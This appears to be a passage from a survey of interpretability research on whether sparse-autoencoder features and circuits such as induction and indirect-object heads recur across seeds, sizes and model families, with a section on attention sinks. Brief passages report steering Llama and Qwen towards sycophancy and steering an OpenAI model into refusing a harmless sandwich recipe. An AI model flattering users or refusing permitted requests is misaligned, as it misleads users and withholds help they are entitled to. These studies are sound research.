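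If the dictionaries from two models match poorly, the models may have different features, or the dictionaries may differ only because SAE training starts from random weights. Researchers can measure the effect of the random start by training two SAEs on the same model, where any mismatch must come from the SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with SAEs that saw the same activations in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Each feature in an SAE has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs every feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if both runs give it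 the same partner and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 both times. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 131,000 features each, trained on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

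Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where the feature was active. A single SAE therefore misses features a researcher would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

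Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging figure in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature in one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of the features were stable (reappearing at least 95% of the time), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing at most 5% of the time).

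The gap between 30% and 75% comes partly from the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match. Both groups got nearly the same matches whether or not they let two features share a partner. Paulo and Belrose also used a Llama dictionary eight times as large as the GPT-2 ones, and they found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows.

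The type of SAE matters as well. Many recent SAEs are of the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. The older type penalises the total size of the entries instead. A third, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them on the same layer of GPT-2, with about 60 entries active per token:

| SAE type | Variation in the activations explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
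|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total size | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable SAE in the table is also the least accurate at reconstruction, so a researcher comparing models may prefer a different type from one who wants the best reconstruction. More training helps, but with TopK the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

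Gerasimov and colleagues also found that individual unstable features have little effect on the model's predictions. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and the predictions still suffered much less. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Taken together, though, the unstable features fill much the same region of the activation space in every run. Different SAEs can divide that region along different directions, so their individual features don't match even though together they cover the same space. To check that SAEs could behave this way, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty features pointed in all directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. Different SAEs recovered the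 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small region is therefore enough to make them unstable, though instability in real models may have other causes too.

A feature missing from a second model's dictionary may therefore still exist in that model. Before concluding that it doesn't, a researcher should train several SAEs on each model, or at least check that the feature is stable in the first. Stability also helps test whether a feature reflects anything the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

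### Features shared by different models

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested both the measuring instrument and the models in one experiment. It compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a language model that has no attention heads. Mamba keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed-size memory and updates it at each token. Both models were trained on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

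Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activity over a million tokens had the highest correlation with it. They then repeated the search with less and less changed between the two sides:

| Compared with Pythia-160M's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from a second set of SAEs on the same model | 0.806 |
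| Features of a Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Features of Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Features of a random SAE | Below 0.2 |

Changing only the SAE's seed reduces the average best correlation from 1 to 0.806. Changing the language model's seed as well lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the model's design lowers it by a further 0.044. The SAE seems to cause more of the mismatch than the models do, though this comparison is rough because correlations do not add up like percentages. The neurons of Pythia and Mamba, compared in the same way, had an average best correlation of only 0.291.

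Features that respond to a single token or punctuation mark often match almost perfectly, while more complex features match less well. Two features for the same broad theme may be active on the same passages but respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one of the two designs.

Unlike the two-way search for orthologs, this search runs in one direction, so several Pythia features can be matched to the same Mamba feature. Wang and colleagues repeated the search starting from Mamba's features, and the results supported the same conclusion.

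*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of features are transferable between Mamba and a transformer. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, because the two studies used different methods. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs that expanded each model's 768 numbers into 24,576 features, so that features sharing neurons could separate. Mohan and colleagues compressed 768 numbers into 230, which forces features together. Their transformer was GPT-2 small, which was trained on different text from Mamba. The 5% figure appears in one sentence of an appendix, with no rule for what counts as transferable, and the same passage gives the similarity of the two models' activations as 0.78. The paper is mainly about improving Mamba, and the 5% is too poorly specified to weigh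 against the other study.

Different rules for what counts as a match can give very different figures, even on the same data. In the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, the average best correlation is 0.68, over 55% of features have a match above 0.7, and over 25% have one above 0.95. Someone could therefore describe the two models as sharing most of their features or about a quarter of them.

Another kind of score measures how features are arranged relative to one another. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, first paired features from two models by the correlation of their activity. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. For the remaining pairs, they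 tested whether the decoder directions are arranged similarly in both models. For example, if "king" is close to "queen" and far from "Tuesday" in one model, the same should be true in the other.

Their main measure finds the combinations of coordinates that correlate best between the two models and averages those correlations. It gave 0.70 for a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. A measure that compares the distances between features directly gave only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. Features for emotions, time and the calendar also kept much of their arrangement between two sizes of Pythia.

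The score of 0.70 shows that where two models have matching features, they tend to arrange them in a related way. It does not mean that the models share 70% of their features, since the filters typically kept only the 20% or so of pairs most likely to correspond. The models in each of the four main pairs came from the same laboratory, so comparing models from different laboratories would be a harder test.

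### How a crosscoder compares two models

Matching two finished dictionaries leaves room for the instrument to divide the models up differently. A crosscoder avoids some of this by learning one dictionary for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used one to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Earlier published work had mostly compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. The procedure is as follows:

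1. Run both models on the same text and record the activations $h^A$ and $h^B$ from a middle layer of each. The models cut text into tokens differently, so the researchers have to pair up positions that cover the same text.
2. Pass each model's activations through its own encoder, average the two results, and keep only the strongest entries. This gives a single list $z$ of active features for both models.
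3. Rebuild each model's activations from $z$ with that model's own decoder, $D^A$ or $D^B$. Every feature $i$ now has a direction $d_i^A$ in one model and a direction $d_i^B$ in the other.
4. Adjust the encoders and decoders to reduce the total error, $\|h^A-D^Az\|_2^2+\|h^B-D^Bz\|_2^2$.

After training, the lengths of a feature's two directions show how much each model uses it:

$$R_i^A=\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

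A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally. A value close to 1 means that model A uses it and model B barely does, and a value close to 0 means the reverse.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss the differences between models because training favours shared features, which reduce the error in rebuilding both models. In the comparison of Llama with Qwen, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average $R$ of 0.89, and none belonged to Llama alone. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They fixed each reserved feature's direction in the other model at zero, so the feature can help to rebuild only its own model.

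### Carrying a direction from one model to another

If the shared part of the dictionary really matches up the two models, it should be able to translate directions that played no part in its training. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. By a separate method, they found a direction in Llama that makes the model more sycophantic when added to its activations. They then picked the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the Qwen directions of the same features:

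$$v^B=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the sycophancy direction and feature $i$ in Llama. For example, a feature with a similarity of 0.3 would count three times as much as one with a similarity of 0.1.

When they added the result to Qwen's activations, Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. The closest of the crosscoder's 131,072 features had a similarity of only 0.38 to the original direction, so the crosscoder had not simply learned a feature for sycophancy. The evidence is mainly that the two models' replies were closely alike, so it shows that a direction can carry over between models from different laboratories, but not how often one will.

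Some translation of this kind is necessary because one model's coordinates have no fixed meaning in another. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, took an SAE trained on one copy of Pythia-70M and applied it to copies trained from other seeds. In the later layers, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. After McCann rotated a copy's activations with a single matrix, fitted on one batch of text, the SAE explained 85–99% of the variation. Steering directions copied without a rotation did not have their original effect.

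McCann's rotations looked completely random, so it is puzzling that separately trained dictionaries for different copies had decoder directions that matched closely without any rotation. Their average cosine similarity was above 0.9 in the middle layers, and chance matches between unrelated coordinates in a 512-dimensional space would be far weaker. Perhaps the dictionaries kept traces of a common starting point. Paulo and Belrose warn of this problem with a published collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, which all started from the same seed.

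### Features found in only one model

In their main comparison of Llama with Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the crosscoder's dictionary for features exclusive to one model. They also trained versions with 1% and 3% reserved. They chose these percentages before training, so the percentages don't estimate how much the models differ. The main crosscoder would have 5% "exclusive" features even if the two models were identical.

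A reserved feature may still be shared by both models. In a test on artificial data with known features, reserving space helped the crosscoder find more of the truly exclusive features, but usually also made it label more shared features as exclusive. For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken checked exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a feature, and steered both models with that feature. Another language model then rated how similar the effects were. A feature got the highest exclusivity score if the map could not reproduce its effect in the other model.

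Most of the reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, but a few did. One in Qwen controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. A feature in Llama produces claims that the United States is superior to other countries. Both features got the highest exclusivity score, and steering the other model with either one had almost no effect.

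Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's, so Llama may still encode information about the Communist Party's positions. More generally, Wang and colleagues warn that if two models represent the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, a crosscoder may record one shared feature as two features, each exclusive to one model.

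The list of exclusive features also depends on how the crosscoder is trained. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five versions, three with different seeds and two with less space reserved. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American one in four. Narrower features, such as one for China's claim to Taiwan, appeared in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using crosscoders for a first screening, followed by other tests, because a feature's absence from one run is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

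Their second comparison was between GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In the OpenAI model they found an unexpected feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. In the DeepSeek model they found a Communist Party feature similar to Qwen's, which they count as a replication. But the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B, so it may well have inherited the feature. Finding the feature again makes it less likely that the first result was an accident of one crosscoder, but it is not evidence that unrelated models develop the same feature.

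## Whether circuits recur across seeds, sizes and model families

Two models can have the same features but connect them differently, so finding the same features in both doesn't show that they have the same circuits. Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same circuit. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines finding two attention heads in layer 4 of a small model that attach adjectives to their nouns. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the heads with the same numbers to do this in another model. A claim that could carry over has to identify the heads by something other than their numbers.

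### Five ways for circuits to match

Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in two models may correspond, inspired by the way neuroscientists compare cells in different brains. Induction heads, which complete repeated text, do well on most of them:

| Axis | Two circuits match if they | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Do the same job | Match in models of various sizes |
| Development | Form at a similar point in training | Match roughly |
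| Relation | Connect to other parts in a similar way | Match by definition, since each relies on a head that looks one token back |
| Position | Sit at a similar depth | Match roughly, relative to the depth of the model |
| Configuration | Occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights | Trott knows of no test |

Trott considers only a match in function strictly necessary. A match on another axis adds confidence, and a mismatch can be informative if it varies with a known property of the models, such as size.

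To try out the scheme, Trott chose about the simplest head there is, one that looks one token back. For a text of $n$ tokens, a head's score is the average attention from each token to the one before it:

$$\frac{a_{2,1}+a_{3,2}+\dots+a_{n,n-1}}{n-1}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that the head gives to token $j$ when processing token $i$. Trott calculated the score on ten English stories at 16 points in training for nine seeds of each of four Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

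In all four model sizes, high-scoring heads appeared after around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier, and their best heads reached higher scores. The curves of the best score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The common onset is better evidence of similarity than these correlations, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly.

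Position was much less regular. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. A researcher could therefore predict roughly when such a head will form in another Pythia model, but would have to search for it. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and did not remove any to test what they contribute.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared every attention head across seeds. They trained 50 copies of each of their two- to eight-layer designs and five copies of each version of GPT-2 small, changing only the seed. They matched each head in one copy to the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention pattern on a set of prompts was most similar, then averaged the similarity over all the copies. In one eight-layer design, the average fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer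 5, then rose in the last layers. The middle layers differed more between copies in deeper models. Weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large during training, made heads considerably more consistent across seeds.

The contrast between layers is probably smaller than those scores imply. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another within a single model, so almost any head there will have a close match in another copy. The middle layers contain the most distinctive heads, which are harder to match by chance. Researchers can't ignore the unstable heads, because in deeper layers they matter more to the model than the stable heads beside them.

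Models from different laboratories can differ even more in which layers contain similar components. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code models of similar size, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs, such as the for loop, and 57 from Rust. Wilam took the neurons that were active whenever a construct appeared and measured what share of them stayed inactive when its keyword appeared without the construct, such as in a comment. Constructs ranked similarly on this measure in the two models, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the most construct-specific layers were around 17 to 19 in Qwen and 6 to 7 in DeepSeek.

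Some of the agreement may come from the programming languages. Wilam notes that the share depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, and a keyword is equally ambiguous for both models. The difference in depth is large, but two models are too few to tell whether the design, the training data or the seed caused it.

### The induction circuit

An attention head computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of each token it can look at. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that token gets. In the earlier example, "Ada Byron wrote to Babbage. Ada", the two heads of the induction circuit use this matching to predict "Byron":

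1. In an early layer, a head that looks one token back copies the identity of each token into the vector of the next one. The vector at "Byron" now records both that the token is "Byron" and that "Ada" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head turns the final "Ada" into a query that matches any vector with "Ada" recorded as the previous token. The vector at "Byron" fits, so "Byron" gets most of the attention.
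3. The induction head copies the identity of "Byron" to the final position, which raises the logit of "Byron".

The second head can search these records only after the first head has written them, so the two heads must be in different layers. The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, and it can complete a random sequence that was not in the training data.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that induction heads form in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens of training. The attention heads Trott studied appear at about the same time, as we would expect if induction heads depend on them.

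Researchers have since found induction heads in models from several laboratories. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports them in Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and SmolLM3. In each case, removing a second group of heads, which track the context, made the induction heads worse at learning from the text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B by how far each departed from its average behaviour. The model's strongest induction head came third, although the ranking was not designed to find induction heads. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) extends the idea to how ESM-3 and ESM-C, two models trained on proteins, detect repeated stretches.

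These are mostly small models with published weights. Outside researchers cannot look for induction heads in most of the strongest models of 2026, because the developers keep the weights private.

The number of heads involved in completing repeated sequences seems to vary a great deal between models. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed heads one by one until a model lost 80% of its ability to complete random repeated sequences. This took 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but only two to six in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

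The counts are hard to compare, though, because six or seven heads share each set in these Qwen models. If every removal disables a whole group, six removals could disable around 40 heads. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and methods.

Whether a model even appears to have the circuit can depend on the test. Pythia-160M did worse than chance on Venkatesh's random sequences, but Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads contributed to its answers on ordinary sentences.

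### The circuit for the indirect object

Those ordinary sentences came from a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure how much higher the logit of "Mary" is than the logit of "John". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small performs the task. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. A second group, the S-inhibition heads, uses this to turn attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the sentence.

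Merullo and colleagues later found the same circuit in GPT-2 medium. Tigges and colleagues found most of its stages in all the Pythia models they tested, which had 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of names that have already appeared, hurt performance in GPT-2 because they suppress the correct name, but help in Pythia because they suppress the wrong one. Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, one of the two kinds that detect the repeated name, while the larger Pythia models did.

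Pythia's developers published copies of each model saved throughout its training, so Tigges and colleagues could also follow the circuit over 300 billion tokens. Individual heads gained and lost roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task.

To check whether the algorithm had changed, they removed each group of heads and compared the effect with that of removing every head that could have affected the same step. The groups generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and the name-mover and copy-suppression heads for more than 70%. These shares stayed stable even as heads changed roles. The mating genes of yeasts show a similar pattern, called developmental system drift, in which the underlying mechanism changes but the outcome stays the same.

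The results are good evidence that a circuit found in one Pythia model will help researchers understand the next. But the tasks were simple enough for small models to learn, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. The models also all came from one family and were trained on the same text.

### Testing for a shared interpretation without stating it

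A comparison like this normally requires someone to interpret both models first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that skips this step. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they generate a sample by altering parts of a model that do not affect its performance on the task. The altered versions should still use the same algorithm.

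One round of the test for models A and B has three steps:

1. Take two versions of each model that differ only in parts the task does not use.
2. Check whether the first version of A is closer to the second version of A than to the first version of B.
3. Make the same check for B.

Two versions are close if a linear map can turn the activations of one into those of the other with little error. If A and B use the same algorithm, B is in effect another version of A, and each check should go either way about equally often. If they use different algorithms, a model should nearly always be closer to its own other version. When this happens $s$ times in $n$ rounds, the score, called congruity, is

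$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

Ten rounds involve 20 checks. The score is 0.9 if a model is closer to its own other version in 11 of them, and 0.1 if it is closer in 19.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They designed six algorithms by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built them into transformers. Four algorithms sorted the list and compared it with the correct sequence, and two counted to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva then generated 100 variants of each transformer, with different designs and weights. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test can also detect partial similarity.

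They then applied it to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier finding that each family has its own version of the circuit.

The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because models in one family also have similar designs and training text, which could raise their scores even if they used different algorithms. The calibration only partly addresses this, because its variants differed in design but not in training text. A pair of models from separate laboratories that use the same circuit would be a better test. The method also still needs some knowledge of the circuit. To generate variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva had to rely on the earlier studies to identify which parts the task does not use.

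Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand Pythia-2.8B. That seems right for the broad algorithm, but someone who studied only the smaller model would not learn about the duplicate-token heads that the larger one uses.

### Circuits that change with the prompt

Before researchers ask whether a circuit carries over to another model, they can ask whether it holds for other prompts in the same model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several variants of each of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences. They found a circuit for each variant automatically and tested it on the others. Their measure, faithfulness, is the share of the model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit processes an altered prompt:

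$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, for the circuit $C$, the whole model $G$ and the model without the circuit, $\varnothing$. A pair of variants transfers both ways if each circuit does about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

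| Task | Pairs | Both ways | One way | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recall which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Add two numbers | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Complete a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplied three-quarters of the pairs. In Qwen, the circuit for recalling the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. The sequence task, which researchers commonly use to study induction, was the only one where every pair transferred both ways. The much-studied indirect-object circuit transferred poorly, though many of its failures were in one direction only, which may mean one variant's circuit contains most of what the other needs.

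In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object sentence. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M grouped by the wording of the sentence. Both GPT-2 groups use the same name-mover head, head 9 of layer 9, but earlier heads send it different signals. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the signals mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, that mark would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

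Automatic methods for finding circuits can also exaggerate how much circuits vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran one such method three times for each of five kinds of input. In Pythia-70M, 87% of the connections that appeared for only one kind of input were found in just one of the three runs, whereas 82% of those common to all five kinds were found in every run. Across five models, this common core alone gave the correct token 72–107% of the probability that the full circuit did. Much of the apparent variety may therefore be noise around a stable core. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by Nainani and colleagues, who found that the original circuit is reused for variants of the indirect-object task, with some extra input connections.

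A stable core is useful only if it is specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five models. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task and defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The task's circuit made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were single neurons.

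But the circuits of heads and blocks were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points for neuron circuits. Neither kind of circuit both recurred from prompt to prompt and was specific to one task. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B did little better than neurons.

This casts doubt on another of Venkatesh's results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, removing a single head in layer 0 was enough to ruin performance on the indirect-object task, and the same was true of factual recall. Venkatesh concludes that each circuit is concentrated in one head. It seems at least as likely that layer 0 does something that nearly every task needs.

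These results limit what a comparison between models can establish. If one team studies GPT-2 on prompts that put the right name first and another studies Pythia on prompts that put it second, their circuits may differ because of the prompts, even if the models would have matched on the same sentences. The choice of method is an equally serious problem. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same model and task, the circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. One of the methods found circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. Two teams using different methods could therefore report different circuits for identical models. A team using that one method on two models could also find similar circuits simply because the method tends to pick out parts that every task needs.

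A claim that two models share a circuit is therefore convincing only if the similarity between their circuits stands out against two baselines within each model. The first is the similarity between circuits found in repeated searches or rewordings of the same task, and the second is the similarity between circuits for unrelated tasks. Sun and Toneva's test includes something like the first baseline, since it compares each model with altered versions of itself.

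### Attention sinks and the gate that removes them

In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Three were attention heads, and one of these gave the start-of-text marker 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. Heavy attention to a token that has little to do with the prediction is called an attention sink. Researchers have found sinks in many transformers, so they might be a candidate for a universal mechanism.

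The usual explanation starts with the design of attention. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy cannot simply ignore every token. Models learn to put the surplus on the first token, whose value vector (the information a head would copy from it) is close to zero, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows. If $a_1$ is the weight on the first token and $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, the output is

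$$\sum_j a_jv_j\approx(1-a_1)\,\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the weighted average over the other tokens. With 95% of its attention on the sink, the head outputs only a twentieth of what it would otherwise copy. The sink works like a volume control.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave models an explicit one. After each head has collected its information, a gate multiplies the result by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. They tested several versions in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. In this design, each token passes through only a few of many small networks, called experts. The share of attention on the first token depended heavily on the kind of gate:

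| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate gates for each head, computed from the current token | 4.8% |
| The same, but with a single number per head | 7.3% |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% |
| Gates that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The sink almost disappears when a gate can turn off each head's output depending on the current token. Much of the sink remains with gates that can't do this. This pattern supports the explanation better than the drop from 46.7% to 4.8% alone, because all of the gates changed the model but only some met the need that produces sinks, which is for a head to be able to turn off its output. Qiu and colleagues also found no sinks in an ordinary (dense) model with 1.7 billion parameters and this kind of gate. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise found that gates that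 respond to the context eliminated sinks, while gates that depend only on a token's position or identity did not.

Attention sinks also depend on design in recent mixture-of-experts models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sinks that rely on a small set of "super experts", to which these models route the sink tokens. Sinks therefore persist in models that use experts, but changing the attention mechanism can remove them. According to the survey, Qwen3-Next uses gates to reduce sinks, while GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned term that absorbs the surplus attention.

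The evidence from other kinds of attention is thinner. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tested a gate and a hybrid attention design in small models. The measure of sinks fell from 0.316 to 0.261 with the gate and 0.183 with the hybrid. But without a gate, the measure ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across seeds, so the study calls the gate result inconclusive. The hybrid never learned the task, so its lower figure is hard to interpret. The small gated models had not learned to close their gates, so their heads still needed sinks. A researcher who tested only these models might wrongly conclude that gates do not work.

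Attention sinks recurred across many models because those models used the same kind of attention. Induction heads probably depend less on that choice, since text contains repeated phrases whatever the model's design. We should expect them to still appear when a gate is added to attention, though a model without attention heads, such as Mamba, would have to detect repeated phrases another way.

The loss of sinks also affects how researchers read attention patterns. In an ordinary transformer, a head that attends mostly to the first token is probably idle. In a gated model, an idle head can attend to any token as long as its gate is closed, so researchers have to check the gate before they interpret the pattern. When researchers compare ordinary models, two idle heads that both attend to the first token will have almost identical attention patterns, and a measure like the one Bali and colleagues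 used would count them as a close match even if they have different functions when active.

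## What a transferable finding saves, and what checking it costs

Finding a circuit in one model saves work on the next only if confirming it there takes less work than finding it from scratch. Likewise, an experiment on rats saves work on humans only if checking that humans respond similarly takes less work than studying humans directly. The saving therefore depends on how much work the check takes as well as on how often findings transfer, and some philosophers of science doubt that a proper check can be done with little work.

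### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers can safely infer from rats to humans only if they have reason to think that the relevant mechanisms are alike. But to have that reason, they must already know a good deal about the human mechanism, which is what they hoped to learn from the rats. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks described this problem in *Evading Causal Disanalogy*, a chapter of their 1996 book *Brute Science*, and Daniel Steel called it the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

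Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, describes a simple case. Suppose experiments on population A show that X causes Z and that Z causes Y. To learn whether X also causes Y in population B, a researcher could check both links there. But those checks would answer the question by themselves, so the work on A would be unnecessary.

LaFollette and Shanks disagree with researchers who say the good record of animal tests makes it unnecessary to compare mechanisms. They argue that a good record only helps with cases like the ones in it. If rats and humans have reacted alike to 80% of the chemicals tested so far, there is an 80% chance that they will react alike to the next one only if the earlier chemicals were a fair sample. Even closely related chemicals can differ. One form of benzopyrene causes cancer in several species, while another, with the same rings in a different arrangement,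 does not. Applying a transfer rate from past cases to a new case is therefore another extrapolation.

### Comparing only the stages likely to differ

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the whole mechanism in the model organism. They then examine the target only at stages where it is likely to differ from the model in a way that matters, preferably stages close to the outcome.

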